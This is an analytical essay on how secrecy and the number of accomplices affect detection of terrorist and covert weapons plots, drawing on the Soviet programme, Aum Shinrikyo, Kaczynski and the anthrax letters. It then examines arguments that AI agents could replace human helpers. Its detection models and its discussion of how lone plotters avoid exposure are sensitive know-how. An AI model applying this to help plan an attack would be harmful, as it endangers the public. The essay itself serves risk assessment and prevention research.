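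People share such knowledge best when they work close together, move between departments and can admit mistakes safely. Secret programmes tend to discourage all three. Their managers spread the work over separate sites, tell people only what their task requires, and may prefer loyal recruits to skilled ones. Staff may also hide bad results if they are punished for failure. On this view, the staff of a well-funded covert programme can still learn slowly.

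Compartmentation can greatly reduce communication within a group. If 100 people may all talk to one another, 4,950 pairs can exchange what they know. Dividing them into ten teams of ten, and letting only the team leaders talk across teams, reduces the number of pairs to 495. An ordinary member who defects can then identify nine colleagues instead of 99. But a technician who solves a problem can also explain it directly to only those nine, and everyone else must hear about it through a leader who may not understand it.

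Exposure and poor coordination are therefore separate problems for large groups. The risk of exposure depends on how many people know enough to give the project away, and whether anyone they tell will act. The difficulty of coordination depends on how many people must learn from one another to do the work. These two numbers can be very different. A factory may employ a hundred people who must cooperate closely but know nothing damaging, while a small group of murderers may share a dangerous secret and need hardly any coordination.

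The earlier formula for the chance of a successful attack, (1 − *p*)^*n* × *q*, combines the two effects. Suppose that twelve people who share information freely each have a 5% risk of exposing the plot (*p*), and that it has a 50% chance of working if nobody stops it (*q*). Their chance of success is 27%. If strict compartmentation cuts *p* to 2% but also cuts *q* to 20%, the group is much less likely to be caught, but its chance of success falls to 16%. Compartmentation could have improved the group's chances if it had reduced *q* by less. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, in effect, that the reduction is usually large in biological work.

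### Did secrecy hold back the Soviet programme?

Her book puts the cost of the Soviet programme at about $35 billion over sixty years. According to the book, officials avoided links between institutes so that nobody would know too much. This caused severe problems when one institute had to develop another's work further. Genetically engineered agents, the programme's main aim in its last two decades, did not get beyond exploratory research. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of the book, also mentions long distances between sites, political interference and scientists who faked results.

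Alibek, by contrast, wrote that the programme was more successful than the Kremlin had dared to hope. As a former deputy chief, he had some reason to present his life's work as formidable, and his new American audience had reason to be interested. But the two verdicts may also rest on different measures of success. The programme disappointed planners who wanted new and reliable battlefield weapons, but it still produced large quantities of dangerous agents.

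Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who took part in the discussion, complains that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never says exactly when a programme counts as successful. He writes that the Sverdlovsk leak, which happened years before the Soviet Union had what the book treats as a proper anthrax weapon, might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the city. A terrorist who wants to kill indiscriminately does not need an army's precision, so failure by military standards offers limited reassurance.

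Hymans also suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation, though they blocked communication, may have helped it by shielding competent scientists from some of Moscow's interference. Scientists in Iraq's small programme could not avoid Saddam Hussein's interference in the same way. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, wonders how such a troubled programme produced anything useful. He thinks it is a poor test of whether genetic engineering could create new weapons, because a programme so badly run might have failed at almost anything.

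The United States ran its biological weapons programme before the treaty and did not have to deny that it existed, but the programme also disappointed the military. Eden and colleagues blame poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and low priority. Hiding from inspectors cannot have caused those problems. Secrecy probably made the Soviet programme slower and more expensive, but large bureaucracies and living organisms are difficult to manage even without it.

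The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a secret programme can be well coordinated. Montgomery credits Robert Oppenheimer, who directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, with keeping bureaucracy to a minimum and encouraging exchange between different parts of the project. The laboratory was closed to outsiders, but many of its scientists could talk to one another. This openness also increased the risk of leaks, and one of the scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed important details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

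### Did secrecy hold back Aum?

Aum's inner circle was small and its members lived and worked close together, so they avoided the Soviet problem of distant institutes that could not share what they learned. Their main problem was that they excluded people who had the skills they lacked, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about choosing loyalty over competence well. Her point about dividing up a large team applies better to the Soviet Union.

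One of her examples from Aum is doubtful. Philip Egert, summarising the book in the same discussion, says that Aum lost tacit knowledge when it had to move its biological work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area because of security worries. The move must have been disruptive, but if Bleek is right that Aum never had a harmful organism, its members had little valuable skill to lose, and staying in Tokyo would not have saved the project.

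The sarin programme is better evidence that poor coordination can make a larger team fail. Tsuchiya made sarin in a small laboratory with a handful of helpers at most. The factory cost an estimated $30 million and had about 100 workers, Aum's largest team, but it never produced any sarin and contributed almost nothing to Aum's attacks. Nakagawa blames its managers, who had never run such a large project and assumed that what worked in the laboratory would work in a factory. Faulty construction and repeated accidents followed. The workers did not expose Aum by talking, but chemical leaks from the factory led the police to take the soil samples that resulted in the newspaper report.

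Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not expect new technologies, including AI, to remove the need for skilled colleagues, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve (summarised in George Mason University, 2024). She was speaking in January 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. Her historical cases show how hard it was for secret organisations to bring the right people together, but they cannot show how much of those people's skill a machine might later supply.

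## Two attackers without accomplices: the Unabomber and the anthrax letters

Theodore Kaczynski, a former university mathematician, sent or planted 16 bombs across the United States between 1978 and 1995. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence scientist, acted alone in posting letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001. Members of Aum could have gone to the police, and a senior scientist did tell Britain about the Soviet programme. Kaczynski had no accomplice who could inform on him, and neither did Ivins, if the FBI is right. In the simple formula, *n* was 1, so secrecy depended only on what the attacker let slip and what people nearby noticed.

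The authorities did not stop either man before his first attack, and took years to identify each of them. Detecting a plot differs from identifying an attacker because before an attack the police have to pick out one dangerous person from the many who are angry or behave oddly, while afterwards they have physical evidence and a worried public. Identifying an attacker can prevent a second attack but not the first, so it offers little protection against someone who plans a single very large one. Neither case was on that scale. Kaczynski killed three people in 17 years and the anthrax letters killed five, whereas Breivik killed 77 in a day.

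### Kaczynski and his brother

The first bomb injured a security guard at Northwestern University, near Chicago, on 25 May 1978. Investigators took the name "Unabomber" from the early targets, universities and airlines (Time, 2013). The bombs became more sophisticated over time. The first death came in 1985, when a bomb killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store in Sacramento (Smithsonian Magazine, *When the Unabomber Was Arrested*). Kaczynski later killed Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, and Gilbert Murray, a timber industry lobbyist. His bombs also injured 23 people.

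According to another article in Time, the FBI had an accurate psychological profile, offered a $1 million reward and did extensive forensic work, but none of this led to Kaczynski. A profile may fit thousands of people, and Kaczynski had no accomplice whom the reward might have tempted to talk.

In 1995 The Washington Post and The New York Times published the bomber's 35,000-word manifesto. Kaczynski's younger brother, David, saw similarities between the manifesto and Theodore's earlier writings, the ABA Journal reports, and approached the FBI through a lawyer in January 1996. Agents interviewed David, compared writing samples and arrested Kaczynski at his cabin in Montana on 3 April 1996, almost 18 years after the first bomb.

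Kaczynski was living in Illinois and working with his father and his brother David when the first bomb went off, but being close to him was not enough to expose him. David knew how his brother wrote and what he believed but apparently knew nothing about the bombs, and the FBI did not know who had written the manifesto. David could make the connection only after newspapers printed the manifesto and he recognised his brother in it. A bomber with no wish to explain himself might have stayed free much longer.

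If each bomb had carried a 25% chance of leading the police to Kaczynski, he would have had only a 1% chance of staying free through all sixteen. At 4% per bomb, his chance would have been about even. But he is famous because he lasted so long. Someone who is caught a week after mailing a single bomb attracts far less attention, so the average risk per bomb among lone bombers could be well above 4%.

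### The anthrax letters

The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) is the fullest official account of the anthrax letters. Two letters, postmarked 18 September 2001, went to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and the New York Post. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least one other probably went to American Media, a publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, although investigators never found it. At least 22 people contracted anthrax and five of them died. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution.

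Nobody realised at first that there had been a crime. Doctors mistook some of the early skin infections for spider bites. Then a Florida hospital admitted two American Media employees with what looked like pneumonia and found that they had anthrax. Officials announced the first diagnosis on 4 October, and the patient, photo editor Robert Stevens, died the next day. The attacker posted the letters to the senators between 6 and 9 October, so the authorities had only a few days to prevent this second mailing.

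In Oregon, officials took a year to learn that the 1984 outbreak was deliberate. In 2001, investigators had reason to suspect terrorism once the Florida hospital diagnosed anthrax, just over two weeks after the first mailing. Letters they recovered on 12 and 15 October confirmed the suspicion. Like Kaczynski, the attacker wanted people to read a message, which helped investigators.

Finding the sender took far longer. The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service usually had 25 to 30 people working on the case full time. They conducted more than 10,000 interviews and investigated 1,040 people, over 400 of them in depth. They also tested 621 mailboxes for contamination before deciding, in August 2002, that all the letters had come from one in Princeton, New Jersey.

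Numerous people told the FBI that they suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked from 1997 to 1999 at the Army institute that also employed Ivins. By August 2002 it was widely known that investigators were interested in Hatfill, but the Department of Justice later ruled him out conclusively. Kaczynski's brother recognised something specific to one man, whereas the people who reported Hatfill seem mostly to have known that he had relevant expertise and access, which other scientists also had.

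Investigators collected samples of the same anthrax strain from laboratories and compared them genetically with the spores in the letters. In 2007 they concluded that the spores derived from a flask labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and looked after. They checked the alibis, records and skills of the few people who had ever had access to the flask, and ruled out everyone but Ivins.

The rest of the evidence against Ivins was circumstantial. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and could not give a good reason for it. Post offices near his home had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used in the attacks. He had a habit of driving long distances to post mail under false names, and the Princeton mailbox stood outside premises used by a student society he had been obsessed with for decades. The Department of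 Justice suggests that he wanted to save his anthrax vaccine research, which was in trouble before the attacks and received new support after them.

Agents searched Ivins's home in November 2007. At a group therapy session in July 2008, he threatened to kill colleagues and others he felt had wronged him. He died on 29 July after an overdose, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010. The San Mateo Daily Journal noted at the time that Ivins had denied involvement and his family and some friends still believed him.

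### How firm is the case against Ivins?

The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its laboratory work. In 2011 the council's committee concluded that the genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source, but that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not examined this possibility rigorously. The letters' contents had not come straight from the flask, so someone would have had to produce them in a separate step.

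The committee also found weaknesses in the comparison samples, because the FBI's instructions to laboratories were too imprecise to ensure that they all prepared samples the same way. The Department of Justice had accused Ivins of submitting a misleading sample, but the committee thought the genetic evidence for this was weaker than prosecutors had said. Near the end of its work, the committee learned of tests at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. The results showed inconsistent traces of the same strain, and the committee called for a more thorough review.

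The Department of Justice had ruled out some people with access to the flask partly because it judged that they lacked the ability to prepare the material. But the committee could not determine what skills the attacker needed, and thought the work could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. If the committee was right, a supposed lack of skill was a weak reason to exclude anyone. There may have been better reasons to exclude some of Ivins's colleagues, such as an alibi.

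Alice Gast, who chaired the committee, told the Associated Press (2011) that the science was consistent with the FBI's conclusions "but not as definitive as stated". The FBI replied that it had also relied on traditional detective work, which the committee had not reviewed. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt.

The circumstantial evidence still makes Ivins a strong suspect, but investigators found much of it because they were already looking closely at him. An intensive search of anyone's emails, rubbish and past will turn up oddities. His late nights in the laboratory are harder to dismiss, because they coincided with both mailings.

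Even if Ivins did not send the letters, whoever did may have acted alone. FBI analysts were almost certain that one person wrote all the letters, which fits a lone attacker but does not rule out a helper who wrote none of them.

### What people could have noticed about Ivins

If Ivins was guilty, he did not need accomplices because his job gave him much of what a team might provide. He had more than 20 years of experience, a laboratory and permission to handle the material. A colleague who saw him at work had no obvious reason to report it, a cover that Steven Pera lacked as a hospital volunteer in Chicago.

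Some people knew that Ivins could be dangerous. One of his therapists said in court papers that he had a history of homicidal threats and plans going back to his student days, and that an earlier psychiatrist had called him homicidal. Good Morning America reported that a panel reviewing his psychiatric records found the warning signs in his medical file, where staff could have seen them if they had looked. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Ivins had not disclosed his mental illness on medical forms and that officials failed to follow up on his behaviour.

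The panel's work has limits as evidence. The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reported that the panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant and that the FBI supplied the case files. Saathoff said the bureau had not reviewed or altered the findings. But the panel knew that the FBI thought Ivins was the killer, which could make almost any troubling remark look like a warning. An article in The Hospitalist also raised the concern that experts who both assess a person and assist investigators risk bias.

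Even if the panel was right, Ivins's therapists seem to have heard about violent feelings and threats but not about the letters, so they probably could not have exposed the plot. The institute could have taken away his access to anthrax because of his mental health, which might have prevented the attack even if nobody had discovered the plot. But a rule that excluded him would also have excluded people who would never have hurt anyone.

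### How often others know

Researchers have tried to measure how often lone attackers reveal themselves. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 people who carried out or planned lone attacks. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 cases in more detail, 43 of them from the earlier sample. In November 2019, the FBI published a study of 52 lone attackers who carried out attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015 and killed 258 people in total, according to HSToday.

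| Study | Others knew of extreme beliefs | Others knew of intentions or preparations |
|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues, 119 people | 79% | 64% (intent, known to family or friends); 58% (details of preparation) |
| Schuurman and colleagues, 55 people | 86% | 26% (specific intentions) |
| FBI, 52 people | No comparable figure | 25% (research, planning or preparation) |

The share of lone attackers whose intentions others knew could therefore be anywhere from a quarter to almost two-thirds. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Schuurman and colleagues counted a specific intention only if the attacker disclosed something like a plan to kill a particular person. They separately measured the desire to commit an unspecified attack, which applied to a third of their sample. Even with no overlap, the two groups would total about 59%, which is still below the higher estimate.

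The studies also handled missing information differently. Gill (2020), in *The Data Collection Challenge*, explains that for *Bombing Alone* three students independently searched press reports and other public sources on each person, then reconciled their answers. News stories seldom mention what people did not do, so the researchers found clear evidence for a "no" less than 5% of the time. They therefore recorded "no" whenever they could not find enough evidence for a "yes". The 36% of attackers whose family and friends supposedly did not know of their intent must include many for whom the press reported nothing either way. In this respect, the 64% whose family and friends were recorded as knowing is more likely to be too low than too high. Schuurman and colleagues kept "unknown" as a separate answer, but one researcher did all their coding, and no second researcher formally checked it.

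Other features of *Bombing Alone* push the figures up. The sample included pairs, and people whom a terrorist group had trained and equipped before they attacked alone, so these cases involved somebody else from the start. Press accounts also rely on relatives and neighbours looking back after an attack or an arrest, when an old remark can take on a new meaning. Gill warns of a similar problem with mental illness, which reporters often suggest on thin evidence.

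A more basic problem is that plotters who tell others are more likely to be caught, and so to appear in a database. Suppose that 200 people plan attacks alone and half of them tell someone. Of the 100 who talk, the police catch 60, 20 attack and 20 give up unnoticed. Of the 100 who keep quiet, the police catch 5, 45 attack and 50 give up unnoticed. Researchers will find 80 people who talked and 50 who did not, and will conclude that 62% of lone plotters tell someone, when the true figure is 50%. Schuurman and colleagues made this problem worse by choosing cases with plenty of information about the preparations, since a person who confides in nobody leaves less information behind.

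The FBI's sample has the opposite bias. Everyone in it launched an attack, so it leaves out people whom the police caught because they had talked. The 25% figure is therefore probably too low for lone plotters in general. It is also different from the 25% risk of detection per person in the simple formula, because nobody stopped any of these 52 attackers in time.

The FBI could draw on case files as well as research and media reports, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. Gill reports that a project with Greater Manchester Police produced results broadly similar to those based on press reports, with more detail about leakage. That study, *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* (2019) by Gill, Corner and colleagues, found that the vast majority of lone attackers in the United Kingdom had shown signs of a grievance, growing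 intent and attack planning. Police files cannot solve the selection problem, though, because they too cover only people who came to the attention of the authorities.

RUSI (2016), a London defence think tank, found a much lower rate of leakage among lone attackers in Europe. Only 46% had revealed extreme views or an intention to act, even though its definition of leakage is broader than most. Religious and right-wing attackers leaked about equally often, but to different people. Friends and family received 45% of the leakage from religious attackers and only 18% of the leakage from right-wing attackers. The difference matters for prevention because relatives and friends have been the first source of information on fewer than a tenth of the mass-casualty plots that US authorities foiled.

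### From concern to a report

Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'* reports that bystanders had worried about the behaviour of all 52 attackers the FBI studied at some point before the attack. Someone knew about research, planning or preparation in only about a quarter of the cases (about 13), and those attacks still happened. Most of the worried people therefore had little to tell the police except that someone they knew was frightening or had changed.

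Writings were even more common than knowledge of a plan. WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019) reports that 96% of attackers produced texts or videos for others to see, and 83% had a history of hostile or aggressive behaviour. Both figures are less useful for prevention than they look. A manifesto that reaches the public on the day of an attack comes too late to prevent it, and Kaczynski's appeared after his third and last killing. Far more people post angry texts or behave aggressively than attack anyone.

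The authorities already knew of many lone attackers too. In Schuurman and colleagues' sample, 49% came into contact with the authorities while planning or preparing, often over unrelated offences, and 27% were suspected of involvement in terrorism. About 62% had contacts with other radicals, and 29% had help with their preparations, although the decision to attack was nearly always their own. Any of these contacts might have noticed the plot or reported it.

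### Do patient attackers leak less?

Attackers who could spend months working on a difficult weapon matter most here, and they may be unusually good at keeping quiet. Schuurman and colleagues found that only 26% of their sample took any steps to keep the plot secret. They name Kaczynski and Breivik as exceptions who guarded their secrets and avoided leakage. They conclude that most lone attackers are detectable, but that the most dangerous "may be the hardest to find".

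One plausible reason to expect this is that a person with the self-control to keep at a frustrating project may also have the self-control not to boast about it. Carus's catalogue of biological cases offers some support, since the people who had dangerous agents were almost never the ones who publicly claimed to have them. But that pattern concerns public threats, so we can infer little from it about what people tell a brother or a friend.

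Patient attackers could also appear more secretive even if patience and discretion were unrelated. Suppose that half of those who begin a long project are careful, with a 1% risk of discovery each month, and half are careless, with a 10% risk. After a year, 89% of the careful people and 28% of the careless ones will still be undetected, so about three-quarters of those who remain will be careful. Either way, someone who has completed a year of preparation is less likely to be indiscreet than someone who has just begun.

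The same arithmetic shows why long projects are risky, since even the careful group shrinks by 11% in a year. In Schuurman and colleagues' data, lone attackers usually began planning and preparing months or even years before the attack, and most forms of preparation started only after the person had begun to leak. Many of those who gave themselves away had therefore been planning for some time, so a long preparation does not by itself identify the discreet attackers.

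Ivins's case adds little evidence in either direction. If he was the sender, he hid the letters from people close to him, and Saathoff was struck by his "ability to lead a parallel life". But he did not hide everything, since he made threats in front of therapists and sent colleagues alarming emails. The low end of the National Research Council's estimate of the preparation time is two or three days, so the letters may not have required months of patience.

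That leaves Kaczynski and Breivik, whom researchers know about because both carried out their attacks. Patient people who confided in someone and went to prison early would not seem especially secretive, and those who quietly gave up are missing from the records. A proper test would compare leakage between people who attempted easy weapons and those who attempted difficult ones, and between people who prepared for short and long periods. In Schuurman and colleagues' sample of 55 people, 62% chose firearms and 44% tried to make explosives, with some doing both, but the study gives leakage rates only for the whole sample.

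## The argument that AI agents could replace a team

Kaczynski spent years improving his bombs, and Ivins, if the FBI is right, drew on more than two decades of laboratory experience. Someone who wants a difficult weapon but lacks that patience or training has to find people who can help, and any of them may talk. AI agents might remove the need to ask. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some attacks take several different skills and more work than one person can do.
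2. Anyone who wants to carry out such an attack must therefore recruit.
3. Recruits may expose the plot, and the need for secrecy makes it harder for them to work together.
4. AI agents could supply the missing skill and labour.
5. A smaller share of such plots would therefore come to light before the attack, and more of them would work.

The first step leaves out most attacks, since a person with a gun or a car needs no team. The second step is too strong, because some people teach themselves or, like Ivins, have a job that provides what a team would. Support for the third is mixed: US databases do not show that each extra member makes a plot more likely to fail, but looking for help does seem risky for a plotter, because some of the people who offer it work for the police.

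*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, states the third step in a way that fits this evidence better. It says AI could increase the risk from bomb plots by making plotters more skilled and by making them harder to detect, partly by reducing their need to contact others for support. In the earlier example, where one in five potential helpers reports to the police, a plotter who needs three helpers has a 49% chance of approaching an informant or officer. If an AI system can replace two of the three, the chance falls to 20%. The plot has only one member in both cases, so counting members would not reveal the change.

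GovAI finds precedents in past plots, where some bombers got advice over the internet from other terrorists. AI systems are acquiring several of these mentors' abilities, such as troubleshooting and tailoring advice to one person. Because the police foil a large share of bomb plots, GovAI thinks assessments of AI should consider whether it helps plotters escape detection, as well as what it teaches them.

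### Large teams and secrecy

Jonas Sandbrink, then a researcher at Oxford, applied the argument to biological weapons in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), drawing on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. On this account, the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and probably held back terrorist groups too. AI systems that can do scientific work with little human input might remove that limit. An agent could divide a project into manageable tasks, run specialised software and give instructions to laboratory robots. Sandbrink expects that covert weapons programmes would benefit if individuals and small groups could do large-scale science in this way.

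Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, such as the feel of handling laboratory equipment. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that people could describe but seldom write down. "Communal" knowledge is the shared expertise of a team, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes. Sandbrink thought that AI assistants could help with weak and communal knowledge but might leave somatic knowledge largely untouched until robots took over the manual work. Communal knowledge matters most for this argument because a lone expert lacks it.

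This version of the argument is more about coordination than exposure. In the earlier example, twelve people who share information freely, each with a 5% risk of exposing the plot, succeed 27% of the time. One person with the same 5% risk, using AI agents that did the same work equally well, would succeed 47.5% of the time, because the agents can share all their information without adding people who might confess.

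The history only partly supports this argument. Scholars disagree about how much of the Soviet programme's trouble came from secrecy and how much from ordinary bureaucracy. AI agents would also remove the bureaucracy, but a small group never had that problem. Aum's leaders sometimes overruled their capable chemist, and they could have ignored good advice from a machine just as easily. In 2023 Sandbrink described these risks as still largely speculative and expected autonomous science in the longer term.

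### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, makes a different argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that anyone able to release a plague today is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career to lose, and that such people seldom want to kill strangers in large numbers. A disturbed loner may want to but lacks the skill. Amodei argues that AI could give the loner the skill of a virologist with a doctorate, so it would no longer be true that people with the ability usually lack the motive.

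Sandbrink argues that AI could reduce the number of people an attack needs, while Amodei argues that it could increase the number of people able to carry one out. If AI let a trained biologist do the work of ten, there would be no more trained biologists than before, but a malicious one would no longer have to recruit. If AI gave Ivins's skills to an angry stranger, an attack that took one person would still take one person, but far more people could do it. In the simple formula, the effect Sandbrink describes would reduce *n*, the number of people in a plot, while the effect Amodei describes would leave *n* unchanged and increase the number of plots that could work.

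Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" includes copies of a model that can work by themselves for weeks and collaborate as people do, which amounts to a team that someone could hire. In the same essay, he argues that autocrats are constrained by needing people to carry out their orders, since there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. Fully automated weapons would have no such limits. Accomplices can act as a similar check on a private plot, as the two recruits in Chicago did in 1972.

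Amodei names Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo as rare cases in which ability and motive came together. He also suggests that skilled people may be less likely than others to want mass killing, but these cases do not show that.

### How likely is a lone biological attack?

In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) tried to estimate the risk that one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, will release an engineered virus that kills more than 10,000 people. Three barriers now make this very unlikely. The attackers would have to identify a virus that could cause an epidemic, acquire the laboratory skills to make it, and plan and carry out the operation, which includes working for months without attracting police attention. The experts Righetti interviewed did not think any one barrier stops everyone.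 Each stops some people, so weakening two at once can raise the risk by more than the sum of weakening each alone.

Righetti multiplies a series of estimates: how many people have the education and money, what share of them could do the laboratory work, what share of those would also overcome the practical obstacles, how many would try in a given year, and how often a release would start an epidemic. The result is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%). The chance rises to about 1.0% a year (0.15% to 13%) if AI systems pass two thresholds and nobody adds safeguards. The first threshold is enabling a further ten in every hundred science graduates to do the laboratory work, and the second is helping people produce an attack plan that expert judges consider satisfactory.

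Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% a year at present and 0.6% with AI. They had seen Righetti's reasoning, so the agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would be. The ranges are wide because the inputs are mostly judgements.

Righetti's own estimate increases sevenfold because more people have the skill and more of them try, so it is a numerical version of Amodei's argument. The increase has little to do with replacing a team, since the share of people who get past the practical obstacles, including the police, is the same with AI as without it. The model also treats one person and five people as a single category, although at a 25% risk per person the simple formula gives them a 25% and a 76% chance of detection.

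Righetti and Amodei differ about motive. Righetti guesses that 0.3 in every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try such an attack in a given year, ten times the rate for other science graduates. Specialists know that the option exists and have more reason to think they would succeed. Amodei is discussing the wish to kill on a huge scale and Righetti the decision to attempt it by one particular method, so they could both be right. But if people avoid the method because they expect to fail, better AI would motivate some of them to try it. Righetti allows for this in the AI scenario by doubling the rate for people without a biology doctorate. Righetti's central figures imply that biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk today and would account for less than a fifth with AI, even though the risk they pose would double.

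Righetti rates the difficulty of avoiding police detection as only low to medium, partly because of an earlier study by Smith and colleagues. In that study, lone attackers averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, while groups averaged 370. Some 80% of the lone attackers and 50% of the groups lasted more than a year. If a lone attacker has a 20% chance of arrest in the first year, the simple formula gives a group of three a 49% chance, close to the 50% of groups in the study that were arrested within a year.

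This is some of the best evidence that working alone delays arrest, but it has two problems. The figures cover only people whom the police eventually arrested, so they leave out attackers who died or escaped. They also include time after an attack, so a bomber who stays free for many years, as Kaczynski did, raises the average for lone attackers even though he didn't spend that long preparing any single attack. Righetti adds that it is unclear how much illegal activity the attackers engaged in during those years.

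### From ten people to one

With a 25% risk per person, going from ten people to one cuts the chance of detection from 94% to 25%. That assumes every discovery starts with a member of the plot or someone close to a member. Some do not. A supplier may report an odd order, a neighbour may complain about a smell, or an inspector may visit a building for an unrelated reason. Let *r* be the chance that something of this kind exposes the plot however many people are in it. The plot then stays secret only if it escapes both dangers:

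P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *r* is 50%, a group of ten faces a 97% chance of detection and one person faces a 62.5% chance. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured *r* and the evidence on *p* is poor.

| Risk per person (*p*) | Risk from other sources (*r*) | Ten people detected | One person detected | Increase in the chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
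| 25% | 0% | 94% | 25% | 13-fold |
| 25% | 50% | 97% | 62.5% | 13-fold |
| 5% | 0% | 40% | 5% | 1.6-fold |
| 5% | 50% | 70% | 52.5% | 1.6-fold |

Adding *r* shrinks the fall in the chance of detection from 69 percentage points to 35, but the chance of escaping detection still rises thirteenfold, from 2.8% to 37.5%. Other sources of discovery halve the number of plots that get through, whether or not the plotter has a team, so they do not reduce the relative advantage of working alone.

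The size of that advantage depends almost entirely on *p*. At 7.5%, apparently the highest value consistent with START's data on groups of four, going from ten people to one only doubles the chance of escape. But those data include many attacks on property, so *p* may well be higher for plots to kill.

It is also doubtful that *r* would stay the same, because, as START suggests, purchases and visits may attract more suspicion when one person makes them all. If *p* is 25%, *r* would have to rise from 50% to 96% for the lone plotter to be as likely to be caught as the team. If *p* is 5%, it would only have to rise to 69%. The team argument can therefore withstand a large rise in *r* only if accomplices are as dangerous to a plot as Woo believes.

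All of these figures compare one person with a team that would otherwise have existed. Most people who want to kill on a large scale could never assemble ten accomplices. Without AI, they would realistically work alone, so AI changes *q*, the chance that their plan works if nobody stops it, but not the number of people in the plot.

Suppose that *p* is 25%, *r* is 50%, and *q* is 50% for a team of ten, 20% for one person with AI agents and 1% for one person without them. The team succeeds 1.4% of the time, the person with agents 7.5% and the person without them 0.4%. Someone who could have raised a team does better with agents, even though the plan itself is less likely to work, because no accomplices can give it away. The improvement is much larger for someone who could not have raised a team, and it comes entirely from skill and labour. If many such people were encouraged to try, the police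 might discover more plots than before even as more attacks succeeded.

### Work that AI leaves to people

A plotter who replaced a team with AI agents would still need materials, somewhere to work and time to do the tasks AI cannot. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian accept that AI may let small groups do what once took larger organisations. But they list practical skill, laboratories, materials and competent organisation as major constraints on biological terrorism, and say that AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". They also say that untrained people often fail under the stress of an attack, and that planning cannot prevent this.

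Physical work matters for detection because it takes time. Suppose that a project takes ten people nine months, and that each person has a 25% risk of exposing it over that time. If AI agents take over 70% of the work, 27 person-months remain. One person would need 27 months to finish and, at the same steady rate, would face a 58% risk of detection, compared with 25% for nine months' work. Without AI agents, one person would need seven and a half years and face a 94% risk, the same as the team. On these assumptions, AI reduces exposure only to the extent that it reduces human work.

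A project can also be discovered through its premises. Righetti mentions an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, which officials found through a building code violation before they knew it was a biological laboratory. Righetti takes this as a sign of weak oversight. It is also an example of *r*, because the violation would have existed however few people worked there.

Sandbrink would reply that laboratory robots may eventually do the manual work too. The powerful AI Amodei describes could order materials and direct experiments through a computer. Both would leave even less work for people, but they would replace some accomplices with companies that sell goods or services, and a company can notice something odd. Whether a company is safer for the plotter than a trusted friend depends on how carefully the company checks.

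### Would attackers use it?

Most lone attackers have chosen simple weapons. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. The gunman who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 needed no scientific training, and he killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters did. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. They found that AI made propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but saw little evidence that it gave terrorists new abilities. They conclude that analysts often overstate the risk.

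Past choices are an imperfect guide, since people may have chosen guns partly because they couldn't manage anything more ambitious. A preference for reliable tools would also stop protecting the public if AI made difficult weapons more reliable. Still, a person who can already kill dozens with a rifle has little reason to spend a year on a project that may fail, with or without AI.

AI might instead improve ordinary attacks. Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (September 2026) that this is the most likely form of misuse. He says incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failure, and AI could reduce both for lone attackers and small cells. He compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks of 2015, which killed 130, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. But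 in Paris several people attacked different places on the same night. An AI agent could have helped plan that, but it could not have replaced the gunmen.

CSIS expects less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent, but it expects no surge of sophisticated plots. Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, who study terrorist innovation, add that small gains in efficiency can compound.

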